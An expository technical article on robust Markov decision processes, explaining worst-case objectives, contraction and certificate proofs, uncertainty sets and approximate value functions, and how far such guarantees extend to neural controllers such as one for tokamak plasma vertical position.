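# What the guarantees of robust Markov decision processes say about trained neural policies

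## The worst-case objective and three claims made about it

Reinforcement learning methods find a control rule by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts the rule to increase the total reward. Robust reinforcement learning aims for a rule that still works when the real system behaves differently from the simulator. Its standard mathematical model, the robust Markov decision process, dates from the mid-2000s and comes with strong proofs for models small enough to solve exactly. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the rule is a neural network, has since adopted the model's objective, but its problems are too large for anyone to compute an exact solution. A paper can therefore contain a correct proof and a trained network that are only loosely related.

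### One coil and one number

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Operators stretch the plasma vertically because this improves confinement, but it also makes the plasma unstable. Once the plasma moves slightly up or down, the displacement grows exponentially unless a force opposes it. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to counter this displacement by controlling the voltage on a single coil, for the EXL-50U tokamak of the Chinese company ENN.

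The task is modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action). At each step the network receives the plasma's height Z relative to the midplane and returns a number between −1 and 1, which software scales to a voltage between −180 and 180 volts. The reward is how much closer the plasma moved to the midplane in that step, |Z at the previous step| − |Z now|. With Z in millimetres, a move from 20 mm to 12 mm from the midplane gives a reward of 8. An episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the plasma drifts 5 cm from the midplane.

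A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state; control engineers call it a controller. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with each later step's reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, the discount factor, a number below 1:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here π is the policy and E is an average over random outcomes. If γ = 0.9 and a plasma goes from 20 mm to 12 to 5, the rewards are 8 and 7, and the return is 8 + 0.9 × 7 = 14.3. If it had gone from 20 to 13 to 5, the return would have been 7 + 0.9 × 8 = 14.2, so discounting slightly favours early progress. The value function gives the expected return from each possible starting state.

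Even this case does not fit the textbook perfectly. An MDP policy acts on the full state. The simulator's state consists of the currents in the coils, plates, vessel and plasma, and has 386 dimensions in the model of the training discharge, but the network gets only one number computed from them.

### The worst case over a set of plants

Xing and colleagues trained on a reconstruction of one discharge, number 17567, which is their nominal model, the single set of dynamics that produces the training data. They did not train against a range of alternative dynamics, and they leave robust design for later work, so what follows is a hypothetical extension of their task.

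Suppose an engineer doubts the reconstruction and writes down every plant (the control engineer's word for the system under control) whose instability grows up to 20% faster or slower than in the nominal model. This collection is the uncertainty set. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return over all models in the set. The robust problem is to find the policy for which that lowest return is highest, and Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust learning algorithms, state it in one line:

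$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi; P)$$

Here P is one model, the curly P is the uncertainty set, and "inf" can be read as "minimum". For example, if the set contains a slow, a nominal and a fast plant, one policy might earn 16, 17 and 2 on them, and another 13, 13 and 11. Ordinary training favours the first policy because it earns more on the nominal plant. Under the max-min objective the second is better, because its lowest return is 11 rather than 2, even though it earns 4 less on the nominal plant. A policy's robust value is its lowest return over the set, so even a bad policy has one. Finding the policy that maximises this value is a separate step.

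*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a game in which an agent chooses actions and an opponent, called nature, chooses the model that is worst for the agent. The limits on nature's choice matter, especially whether it can choose the worst probabilities separately in each state (an assumption called rectangularity).

The choice of the set of models has a weaker basis than the mathematics suggests. A common choice is a ball, which contains all models within some distance of the nominal one, as in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Others use a short list. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) uses three pole lengths for a cart that balances a pole, and remarks that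 picking such sets by hand is common practice. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) objects that it is not clear how to obtain the sets. Any later guarantee covers only the models in the set, so a proof for plasma growth up to 20% faster than in the nominal model does not apply if the real plasma grows 30% faster.

### How the network gets its weights

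When a model has few states, a computer can store one value per state and repeat an update until the values barely change. Plasma height is continuous, so a computer can't store a value for every state. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses function approximation, representing values or policies with a formula that has a limited number of parameters. Here the formula is a neural network, and its parameters are its weights. The EXL-50U network has four layers of 256 units, or roughly 200,000 weights.

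Most of these methods train two networks side by side. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, who worked on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, describe them as an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic, which approximates the expected return of that policy. The current actor runs in the simulator (Tracey and colleagues ran 1,000 copies of theirs), and the program records transitions: state, action, reward, next state. It then fits the critic. For each sampled transition it compares the critic's estimate V for the present state with a target, the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state, and changes the weights to shrink the squared difference:

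$$\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)^2$$

The target also contains an estimate, so early in training the critic is partly fitted to its own errors. Mankowitz and colleagues make the target robust by replacing its next-state value with the lowest such value over the models in the set.

The program then updates the actor. It computes a gradient, the direction in weight space that makes actions with better-than-expected results more probable, and takes a small step along it. Xing and colleagues use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular method that computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. PPO removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1, so that one batch of data cannot change the policy too much. The program then collects new transitions and repeats the loop.

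Xing and colleagues stopped training after 100,000 simulator steps. That is about a hundred rounds at 1,024 steps per batch, or ten seconds of plasma at the machine's control rate of 10,000 steps per second. Another common practice is to save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and keep whichever scored best. Neither rule tests whether the weights have reached a solution to any problem. The best checkpoint's score may also be partly due to luck in the evaluation.

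Tracey and colleagues write that many ways of scaling their reward should in theory leave the optimal policy nearly unchanged, but that the choice matters in practice because they rely on gradient descent and "do not have a perfect global optimizer". Rewards with nearly the same optimal policy can therefore produce quite different trained networks.

### Three claims about one controller

Suppose somebody has trained a plasma controller with a robust algorithm for the 20% set, and the highest robust value any policy can reach is 11. A paper about this controller might contain each of the following sentences.

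- Objective-level: "The exact solution of the max-min problem earns an expected return of at least 11 on every plant in the set."
- Algorithm-level: "With enough samples and suitable step sizes, the training procedure approaches that robust value, up to the error caused by the network's limited form."
- Network-level: "The weights saved at step 100,000 earn an expected return of at least 10 on every plant in the set."

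The objective-level claim follows almost directly from the definition of the robust value. The harder part is showing that an optimal policy exists and can be computed. The algorithm-level claim is about a procedure under stated conditions. Zhou and colleagues word theirs carefully, claiming convergence "to the optimal robust policy within the function approximation error". The network-level claim is about one particular trained network.

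The first two sentences can be true while the last is false. A statement about what happens with enough samples does not establish what has happened after 100,000. Some proofs give a bound for a finite number of steps, but often only for the average over training runs. Suppose nine runs out of ten end with a robust value of 10 and the tenth with −10. The average shortfall from 11 is then (9 × 1 + 21) / 10 = 3, so a theorem that bounds the average shortfall at 3 is correct. The tenth network still drives the plasma away from the centre on some plant in the set. The proof may also assume step sizes, sampling or a form of approximation that the code did not use, in which case it does not apply to the run.

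Conversely, a network can have a good worst-case return even if it is far from optimal and was trained by a procedure with no proven guarantees, so the levels do not build on one another.

Authors do move between these claims without proving the step. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that the robust Bellman operator, which sets a state's value to its reward plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state, has a single fixed point for a given policy. Two sentences later, they write that fitting the policy network "yields a robust network policy", and they justify the step only with the word "intuitively". That is a fine reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the network is robust, because the fixed-point result assumes the operator is applied exactly to every state and the network is fitted by minimizing squared errors on samples.

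A certificate would settle the network-level claim. This is a checkable proof that a given policy, with its weights frozen, meets a stated bound for every model or disturbance in a stated set. A sceptic can check it without trusting how the weights were trained. This kind of checking is familiar for a fixed policy in a finite model. Suilen and colleagues treat computing a policy's value as the same task as verifying the Markov chain (the process of random moves between states) that results once the policy has fixed the actions. Certifying a neural controller with a continuous input is harder because there is no finite list of states to check.

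Tests are weaker than certificates because they give only an upper bound on the robust value, while a certificate gives a lower bound. When a network runs on a thousand plants from the set, the robust value is no higher than the worst return found, ignoring estimation noise, but it could be lower because an untested plant may be worse.

### Disturbed dynamics, disturbed actions, disturbed observations

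So far only the plant has been uncertain, but other parts of real control loops go wrong too. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks for robust learning, groups these problems by where they enter the loop, and all of them occur in the tokamak.

| Disturbance in | What changes | On EXL-50U |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The transition probabilities; the policy still receives the true state, and its action reaches the plant intact | The plasma current falls late in a discharge, and the plasma responds differently |
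| Actions | The action, somewhere between the policy and the plant | The applied voltage differs from the command by a gain and a constant bias |
| Observations | The reading that the policy receives; the true state stays as it was | The position signal carries noise, an offset and a delay |

The usual robust MDP covers the dynamics row. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from the observations row with the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position. An error in the reading does not move the car, but a route planned from the wrong position can lead it into a wall.

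When the dynamics shift, the policy can still respond to an accurate reading of the plasma's position. But if the reading may be off by 3 mm, a plasma 3 mm too high and one 3 mm too low can both read as zero, and the policy has to choose one response for both even though they need opposite corrections. A sensor error also can't be rewritten as a single change of plant that works for every policy, because the harm depends on what the particular policy does with the false reading.

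Disturbed actions are closer to disturbed dynamics. If the power supply delivers 90% of the commanded voltage, the policy is effectively controlling a plant that responds 10% less. Tessler and colleagues define two versions. In one, an adversary's action replaces the chosen one with a fixed probability, like a sudden shove; in the other, the adversary blends its own action into every command, like a steady push. They show that the replacement version is a robust MDP with a particular kind of uncertainty set, so results about robust MDPs with such sets apply to it. Without a proof of this kind, a guarantee about disturbed dynamics is no evidence of robustness to disturbed sensor readings. Gu and colleagues say one weakness of existing robust policies is that they were designed for a single type of disruption, and Chen and colleagues warn that robustness to one shift need not extend to another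 or to several at once.

A controller that fails in a simulator only requires a restart, but an uncontrolled vertical displacement on EXL-50U can put severe electromagnetic loads on the structure. Xing and colleagues count 95 disruptions, abrupt losses of the plasma, in a series of 251 discharges, and attribute 77% of the disruptions to vertical displacement. Operators cannot intervene by hand because tokamak instabilities can grow within milliseconds, as *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains for another machine. Averages over training runs are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't protect the vessel if the weights controlling the coil came from a run that produced a bad controller.

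## Proofs for small models solved exactly

When a model has few states and actions, a computer can find the policy with the highest robust value, and anyone can then check the guaranteed return. Most of the theory comes from three papers. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the standard methods for solving an MDP also work for the worst case if the transition probabilities can vary separately for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, studied the same problem at about the same time, focusing on errors in estimated probabilities. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) used past observations to derive a policy whose worst-case return holds with a chosen confidence.

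### A plant with two states

Suppose the plasma controller's environment had only two states, "holding" and "lost". Each step in the holding state earns a reward. A lost plasma stays lost and earns 0 from then on, which makes "lost" an absorbing state. The discount factor is 0.9.

The controller has an aggressive action, which earns 1 per step, and a cautious one, which earns 0.8. An engineer estimates that either action loses the plasma with probability 0.02 per step, but trusts the estimate much more for the cautious action. If the controller takes the same action forever and the loss probability is p, the value V of the holding state is the reward r plus 0.9 times V if the plasma survives:

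$$V = r + 0.9\,(1-p)\,V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{r}{0.1 + 0.9\,p}$$

| Action | Reward | Nominal loss probability | Uncertainty set | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.10 | 8.47 | 5.26 |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 6.78 | 6.30 |

The aggressive action is clearly better on the nominal model, but the cautious action is better in the worst case. The robust policy is therefore cautious, and its nominal return is 20% lower than the aggressive policy's. The worst-case ranking depends on the uncertainty set as much as on the plant. If the upper end of the aggressive action's interval were 0.05 instead of 0.10, that action's worst-case value would be 6.90 and the robust policy would be aggressive.

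The cautious policy is guaranteed a value of at least 6.30 on every model in the set. If the true loss probability under the cautious action is 0.06, the policy's value is only 0.8 / 0.154 = 5.19. The guarantee fails because the true model is outside the set. In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) therefore tie reliable performance to calibrating the set so that it contains the true probabilities.

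### Why the robust update converges

A formula is enough for one live state and two actions. Larger models need value iteration, which starts from any guess V and applies the robust Bellman operator again and again. Here is the operator T with the choice of action built in:

$$(TV)(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

The set P(s,a) contains the next-state distributions that nature may choose from when the policy takes action a in state s. Iyengar proves that T is a contraction, meaning that if two value functions U and V differ by at most d in every state, then TU and TV differ by at most γd in every state.

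1. By the definition of d, U(s′) ≤ V(s′) + d for every next state s′.
2. Fix an action and a distribution p. Probabilities sum to 1, so the average of U under p is at most the average of V plus d. After discounting and adding the reward, the figure for U is at most the figure for V plus γd.
3. Let nature minimise. Under the p that is worst for V, the figure for U is at most V's worst case plus γd. U's own worst case is no higher than that, so the inequality survives the minimum.
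4. Let the policy maximise. The action that is best for U gives V at least U's result minus γd, and V's own best action does no worse. Hence TU ≤ TV + γd in every state. Swapping U and V gives the reverse bound.

Iyengar's version also covers sets in which no p attains the infimum. It uses a p whose value is within ε of the infimum and lets ε shrink to zero.

In the two-state plant, suppose the value functions U and V assign 6 and 5 to the holding state, and both assign 0 to the lost state. After one update, their values for the holding state are 6.038 and 5.165, so the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.873.

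T has at most one fixed point. If it left two functions unchanged, the gap d between them would satisfy d ≤ 0.9d, so d would be 0 and the functions would be the same. A fixed point exists because each round of updates changes the values by at most 0.9 times as much as the round before, so the values converge. They converge to the fixed point from any starting guess, and after k rounds the error is at most 0.9^k times the initial error.

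With a starting guess of 0, successive updates give the holding value in the example as 1, 1.81, 2.47, 3.00, 3.43 and 3.79, rising toward 6.30. The aggressive action gives the larger value for the first five updates. From the sixth on, the cautious action does, because the plasma's estimated future value has risen above 3.17 and the aggressive action's added risk of losing it outweighs the extra 0.2 of reward. After 62 updates, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01.

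The contraction lets a program bound its error without knowing the right answer. The remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change, or 9 times that change when γ is 0.9. Iyengar bases the stopping rule on this bound.

The final values determine the policy, which takes the action that attains the maximum in each state. It is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Iyengar shows that policies which randomise or remember the past cannot achieve a higher robust value.

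For sets that are balls around the nominal probabilities, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Value Iteration for s-rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reduce the inner minimum to a penalty. The robust update equals the nominal update minus the discount factor times the radius times a measure of how much V varies between states, provided the radius is small enough that no probability turns negative. In the example, the nominal update of V = 6 under the cautious action is 6.092 and the penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 × 6 = 0.054, so the robust update is 6.038. Nature can do harm only by moving probability from high-value states to low-value ones, so a policy whose value is nearly the same in every state loses little.

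Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the short conference version of their work, that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar, however, measured a slowdown. With 500 states and ten actions, ordinary and robust value iteration both needed a little over 150 rounds, but the ordinary version took about 4.7 seconds and the robust version about 8.7. With 2,000 states, the times were 136 and 650 seconds, though Iyengar warns that the code still needed optimising.

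### From a fixed point to a promised return

The contraction proof uses only the separate sets P(s,a). It shows that the update has a single fixed point, but not that this fixed point is the lowest return over the models the engineer had in mind. Iyengar criticizes an early report by Nilim and El Ghaoui on this point, because it contained the robust recursion but did not prove that the solution was the robust value of any policy.

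Rectangularity means that nature's choice in one state and step places no limit on its choices elsewhere. The worst case over a whole episode then splits into a worst case for the present step and a worst case for the rest, which is exactly what the recursion computes. Nilim and El Ghaoui state this result as a theorem in their conference paper. They add that the value is the same whether the controller or nature commits first, a property they call perfect duality.

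The recursion also lets nature pick new transition probabilities at each visit to a state, whereas a real plant with an unknown constant keeps the same constant. Iyengar proves that fixed and changing probabilities give the same worst-case value when the policy is stationary, because nature's best reply to a stationary policy is a fixed model.

Iyengar also suggests that a controller facing a fixed but unknown model should learn from experience instead of playing a stationary policy. Learning may well earn more on the milder models in the set, but it cannot improve the worst case. By duality, the set contains a worst model on which even a controller that knew the model could not earn more than the robust value.

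### The lower-bound test

Suppose somebody hands over a policy π without explaining where it came from, together with a function V and the claim that π earns at least V on every model in the set. Computing the optimal policy is unnecessary. It is enough to check one inequality in each state:

$$V(s)\ \le\ r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')$$

The right-hand side is the robust update of V under π. If V is less than or equal to this update in every state, V is a lower bound on the policy's robust value.

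To see why, pick any model in the set and let the policy run on it from state s₀. The model's own probabilities can't be worse than the minimum, so V(s₀) is at most the first reward plus γ times the expected value of V at the next state. The same inequality holds there, so it can replace V at the next state by a reward and a further V, now discounted twice. After n steps:

$$V(s_0)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_n)\big]$$

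V is bounded, so as n grows the last term vanishes and the sum converges to the policy's expected return on this model. Since the model was an arbitrary member of the set, V is no higher than the policy's expected return on any model in the set, including the worst.

For the cautious policy, with the lost state's value set to 0, V = 6 passes the test because its update, 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.97 × 6 = 6.04, is larger than 6. V = 6.5 fails because its update is 6.47, which is smaller than 6.5. Iyengar proves that the largest function satisfying all the inequalities is the robust value, here 6.30, so the test can in principle give an exact bound.

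A function V can fail the test and still be a valid lower bound. Suppose V is 6 for the holding state and −10 for the lost state. Both numbers are below the true values of 6.30 and 0, but the test fails because the −10 lowers the holding state's update to 5.77, which is less than 6. Near misses are easy to repair. If V exceeds its update by at most δ in every state, subtracting δ/(1 − γ) from V everywhere makes it pass. V = 6.5 misses by 0.0255, so 6.5 − 0.255 = 6.245 is a valid bound for the cautious policy.

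The derivation does not require π to be optimal. The aggressive policy passes the test with V = 5, since 1 + 0.9 × 0.90 × 5 = 5.05, and this certifies a return of at least 5 even though the policy is not optimal on robust grounds. Stopping value iteration early does not invalidate such a certificate either. After five updates, value iteration gives the aggressive policy and a value of 3.43. This is the wrong policy, and 3.43 is well below the policy's robust value of 5.26, but 3.43 passes the test (its update is 3.78) and is a true lower bound.

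All this holds only if the check covers every state. If the table assigns 7 to the holding state and 20 to the lost state, the holding state passes because its update is 7.22. Someone who checked only that state would certify a return of 7 for a policy whose robust value is 6.30. The lost state fails because its value of 20 exceeds its update of 18. This mistake is easy to see in a two-state table, but checking a neural critic requires other methods.

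### What rectangularity costs

The test requires a weaker assumption than the recursion. Its derivation holds whenever the sets P(s,a) contain all the probabilities that the engineer's models use, even if the models tie the probabilities in different states together. An engineer can therefore enclose a tied set in a rectangular one, solve the problem for the larger set, and still have a valid guarantee. That guarantee must also cover the models in the larger set that the engineer never considered plausible.

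An urn example that Iyengar takes from decision theory shows how much a rectangular model can underestimate a value. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet pays 1 if the ball is red, so its expected value is 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and green. But a rectangular model allows a different mix at each stage. In the worst case for the first stage, all 60 are green, so the ball has a 1/3 chance of not being green. In the worst case for the second, all 60 are blue, so a ball that isn't green has a 1/3 chance of being red. Multiplying the two gives the bet a robust value of 1/9, although the same 60 balls can't be both all green and all blue.

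Physical plants raise the same difficulty. In the hypothetical plasma problem, the unknown is one growth rate that applies at every height. A rectangular set lets the rate vary with height within a single episode, taking whichever value is worst at each one. Iyengar considers rectangularity reasonable when conditions can change between visits to a state, as in road traffic, but doubtful for data networks, which return to the same state before anything has changed.

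Dropping rectangularity altogether is impractical. According to Kumar and colleagues, Wiesemann and colleagues proved that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, even for convex sets. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that even computing the robust value of one given policy is NP-hard for general sets, and proves that finding the best non-randomised policy is NP-hard in a static version of the problem.

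S-rectangularity is a weaker assumption that lies between the extremes. Nature still chooses separately for each state, but Wang and colleagues explain that it must choose without observing the action, so randomising can help. For example, suppose two actions both give a reward of 0.8 and lose the plasma with probability 0.01, except that nature may raise the loss probability of one of them to 0.05. A policy that always takes the same action faces a loss probability of 0.05 and has a robust value of 5.52, while one that tosses a fair coin at each step faces an average of 0.03 and has a value of 6.30. Under full rectangularity, nature could raise the loss probability of both actions, and randomising would not help.

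The weaker assumption makes each update harder to compute. For one common family of s-rectangular sets, Kumar and colleagues report that the work required by plain linear programming grows as the number of states to the power 5.5, so doubling the states multiplies the work by about 45. Their own method reduces the exponent to 2.

Wang and colleagues show that gradient steps can reach the optimum too, as long as the model is tabular, with one policy entry per state and action. In their method, an inner loop searches for the worst model for the current policy, to within a tolerance. An outer loop then moves the policy a small step along the gradient computed on that model. Each round's tolerance must be no more than the previous round's multiplied by the discount factor, because an imprecise inner search can make the policy oscillate.

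The convergence proof is harder than the one for ordinary MDPs because the worst-case return is neither convex nor concave in the policy and has kinks where the worst model changes. The outer loop does not need rectangularity, only an inner loop that finds the worst model accurately enough. Finding that model is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets.

### Sets estimated from data

So far the engineer has simply written down the range 0.01 to 0.03. Iyengar derives such ranges from a log of past transitions. For each state and action, count how often each next state followed and use the frequencies as the estimate p̂. The set then contains every distribution p whose relative entropy to the estimate is at most some radius t:

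$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\ \le\ t, \qquad t = \frac{F^{-1}_{|S|-1}(\omega)}{2n}$$

Here n is the number of observations of that state and action, ω is the desired confidence, |S| is the number of states, and F⁻¹ is the quantile function of the chi-square distribution with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom.

This determines how many samples the engineer needs. In the two-state plant, the 95% quantile is 3.84. If the log gives a loss frequency of 0.02 for the cautious action, the radius must be about 0.0022 for the set to end at 0.03, so the engineer needs roughly 870 recorded steps with that action. Models with more states need far more data. With 500 states, the quantile is about 552, and the same radius requires about 125,000 observations for each state and action. With ten actions per state, the total exceeds 600 million.

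The result assumes that the log comes from one unchanging system, that it records states exactly, and that n is large. The last condition can easily fail when the dangerous event is rare. Suppose the true loss probability is 0.02 and the engineer has 100 steps of data. There is a 13% chance that the log contains no losses. The estimated loss probability is then 0, the relative entropy of any other value is infinite, and the set contains only 0. The robust calculation then gives a guaranteed return of 8.00 for a policy that earns 6.78.

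Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets swap the two distributions in the formula, so they can include distributions that give positive probability to events absent from the data. At the same radius, after 100 steps without a loss, the set includes loss probabilities up to 0.019. The guarantee drops to 6.83, which is still slightly too high.

Iyengar's confidence level also applies to only one state and action at a time, but the proof of a policy's return requires the sets to contain the true transition probabilities in every state the policy may visit. If each of 500 independent sets does so with probability 95%, the chance that all of them do is practically zero. Guaranteeing 95% for all 5,000 state-action pairs at once requires a confidence level of about 99.999% for each, and therefore more data. Wiesemann and colleagues give a guarantee for the whole model. Their confidence region contains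 all the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, so the policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with the same confidence.

Iyengar tested the relative-entropy sets on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the only decision is when to stop. For the smaller problems, which had 100 states, the model was estimated from a million recorded transitions. At 95% confidence, the robust policy did about 15% worse than the ordinary policy on the nominal model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states. These figures come from three runs that Iyengar calls preliminary, and they measure the worst case over the estimated set, so they don't show whether that set was well chosen.

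All of these methods store one value per state. Iyengar restricted the theory to problems where ordinary dynamic programming is practical, and left a robust version of approximate dynamic programming to future work. The EXL-50U simulator is far too large for ordinary dynamic programming, since a grid with just two points in each of its 386 dimensions would have more than 10¹¹⁶ entries.

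## Proofs that allow approximate value functions

A plant with hundreds of state dimensions needs a value function with far fewer numbers than states. The simplest choice is a linear family. An engineer picks features of the state, such as the plasma's height, its speed and their squares, and the program looks for weights w that bring the weighted sum of the features φ(s) close to the value:

$$V_w(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$$

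A robust Bellman update of a function in the family usually gives a function outside it. After each update, the program therefore projects the result back onto the family by choosing the member with the smallest squared error, averaged over the states visited in the training data. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (Tamar, Mannor and Xu, 2014) uses this method to solve large robust MDPs approximately. Several later proofs use the paper's condition for convergence.

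### How a projection can undo the contraction

One example has two states, A and B, and a family of value functions with a single weight w, which gives A the value w and B the value 2w. Every reward is 0, so both states have a true robust value of 0, which the family represents exactly when w = 0. In the nominal model, each state leads to A or B with equal probability, so both appear equally often in the data. Nature may choose any probability of moving to B from 0.5 to 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

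The starting point w = −1 gives the values −1 and −2. The worst-case transition takes both states to B, so the robust update is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 in both. The family cannot represent two equal nonzero values, so the update is replaced by the closest fit, w = −1.08. The next round gives w = −1.17. After 50 rounds the estimate for B is about −94, and it keeps falling.

| Stage | Largest error at either state | Root-mean-square error |
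|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| After the robust update | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| After the projection | 2.16 | 1.71 |

The robust update shrinks the largest error, as in Iyengar's contraction proof, while the projection shrinks the root-mean-square error. But each step can increase the error that the other shrinks, and here the two together make both errors grow.

This problem disappears without the uncertainty. If the probability is fixed at 0.5, w goes from −1 to −0.81 in one round and continues towards 0. This is because averaging over next states under the dynamics that generated the data cannot raise the root-mean-square error. The robust update averages under a different model, which may put most of its weight on states that appear less often in the data.

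### A limit on how far a probability may rise

Tamar and colleagues restore the contraction by restricting the uncertainty set. They require some β below 1 such that, for every model p in the set and all non-terminal states s and s′,

$$\gamma\, p(s' \mid s) \le \beta\, \hat p(s' \mid s)$$

Here p̂ stands for the dynamics that produced the data, normally the nominal model under the current policy. The proof takes four steps.

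1. By the argument for the exact case, the robust updates of two functions U and V differ at a state by at most γ times the average of |U − V| under some model in the set.
2. By the condition, this is at most β times the average of |U − V| under the nominal model.
3. Averaging under the nominal model does not raise the root-mean-square difference, so the robust update shrinks it by a factor of β.
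4. The projection does not raise it either, so the two steps together are a contraction.

The repeated updates therefore converge to a single value function, whose root-mean-square error is at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the best approximation in the family. Without terminal states, β is at least γ because the probabilities on each side sum to 1, so at γ = 0.99 the multiplier is at least 100. If the uncertainty set allows probabilities to rise by half a percent, the multiplier is 198.

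The condition is strict when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, no probability may rise by more than about 1% of its nominal value. At γ = 0.9, the limit is about 11%, so a probability of 0.02 may rise to 0.022.

The two-state plasma plant from the exact theory, whose loss probability may reach 0.03, satisfies the condition only because its lost state is terminal. The value of that state is always 0, and transitions to it are exempt, so only the probability of staying in the holding state counts, and 0.9 × 0.99 / 0.98 gives a β of 0.91. If the plasma could recover from the lost state, transitions to it would count, and a set reaching 0.03 would be too large. Ordinary states are not exempt, even if the program stores their values exactly. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013), an earlier version of the work, reports that the iteration may diverge if the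 condition fails at just one such state.

The exemption helps most in optimal stopping problems, because the action "stop" always leads to a terminal state. If the condition holds for the policy that never stops, it holds for every policy. The main application in both versions of the work is an optimal stopping problem, deciding when to exercise an option to sell a stock.

The condition has a worse consequence for physical plants. A next state with nominal probability 0 must have probability 0 in every model in the set. A deterministic simulator sends each state and action to exactly one next state, so a set built around it can contain no other model. Suppose an engineer wants the set to include plasmas that grow up to 20% faster than in a deterministic simulator. A faster plasma reaches a height that has probability 0 in the simulator, so the condition fails at any discount factor above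 0. Adding Gaussian noise to the simulator doesn't help, because the ratio of two Gaussian densities with different centres has no upper limit.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the example with A and B, it holds when nature can raise the probability of B to at most about 0.55, but the iteration converges for any limit below about 0.85. Tamar and colleagues severely violated the condition in their experiments and never saw the method fail to converge. They still consider the condition useful for indicating where problems may occur.

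Approximations such as grid tiles, kernel smoothing and nearest-neighbour averages need no condition, because they replace each value with an average of other values. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so this kind of projection never increases the largest error, and combining it with the robust update still gives a contraction. However, a grid fine enough for a plant with many dimensions needs too many tiles.

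### From an inaccurate value to a worse policy

A user cares about the return of the policy, and a value function that is slightly wrong can lead to a policy that is much worse. Suppose value iteration uses an approximation V_k in round k, and each new approximation differs from the exact robust update by at most ε at every state:

$$\max_s |V_{k+1}(s) - (TV_k)(s)| \le \epsilon$$

Let V\* be the optimal robust value, let π be the policy that takes the best action according to V_k, and let ‖·‖ be the largest absolute value over all states. A bound on the loss of π follows from the contraction alone.

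1. V\* is the fixed point of T, so ‖V\* − V_{k+1}‖ is at most γ‖V\* − V_k‖ + ε. Adding up the rounds gives ‖V\* − V_k‖ ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γᵏ‖V\* − V₀‖. Call the right-hand side e.
2. Let V^π be the robust value of π. The exact update for V\* and the update for V_k differ by at most γe. Following π from V_k instead of from V^π changes the update by at most γ‖V_k − V^π‖, which is at most γ(e + ‖V\* − V^π‖).
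3. Hence ‖V\* − V^π‖ ≤ 2γe + γ‖V\* − V^π‖, and so ‖V\* − V^π‖ ≤ 2γe/(1 − γ).

Substituting e gives the bound:

$$\|V^* - V^{\pi}\| \le \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\gamma^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}\|V^* - V_0\|$$

The last term vanishes as k grows. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting guess of 0, it takes about 985 rounds to fall below 1. The other term doesn't depend on k, and it multiplies ε by 2 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 19,800, while no policy's return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 0.005, and guaranteeing a return within 10 of the optimum requires an ε of about 0.0005. At γ = 0.9, the factor is only 180.

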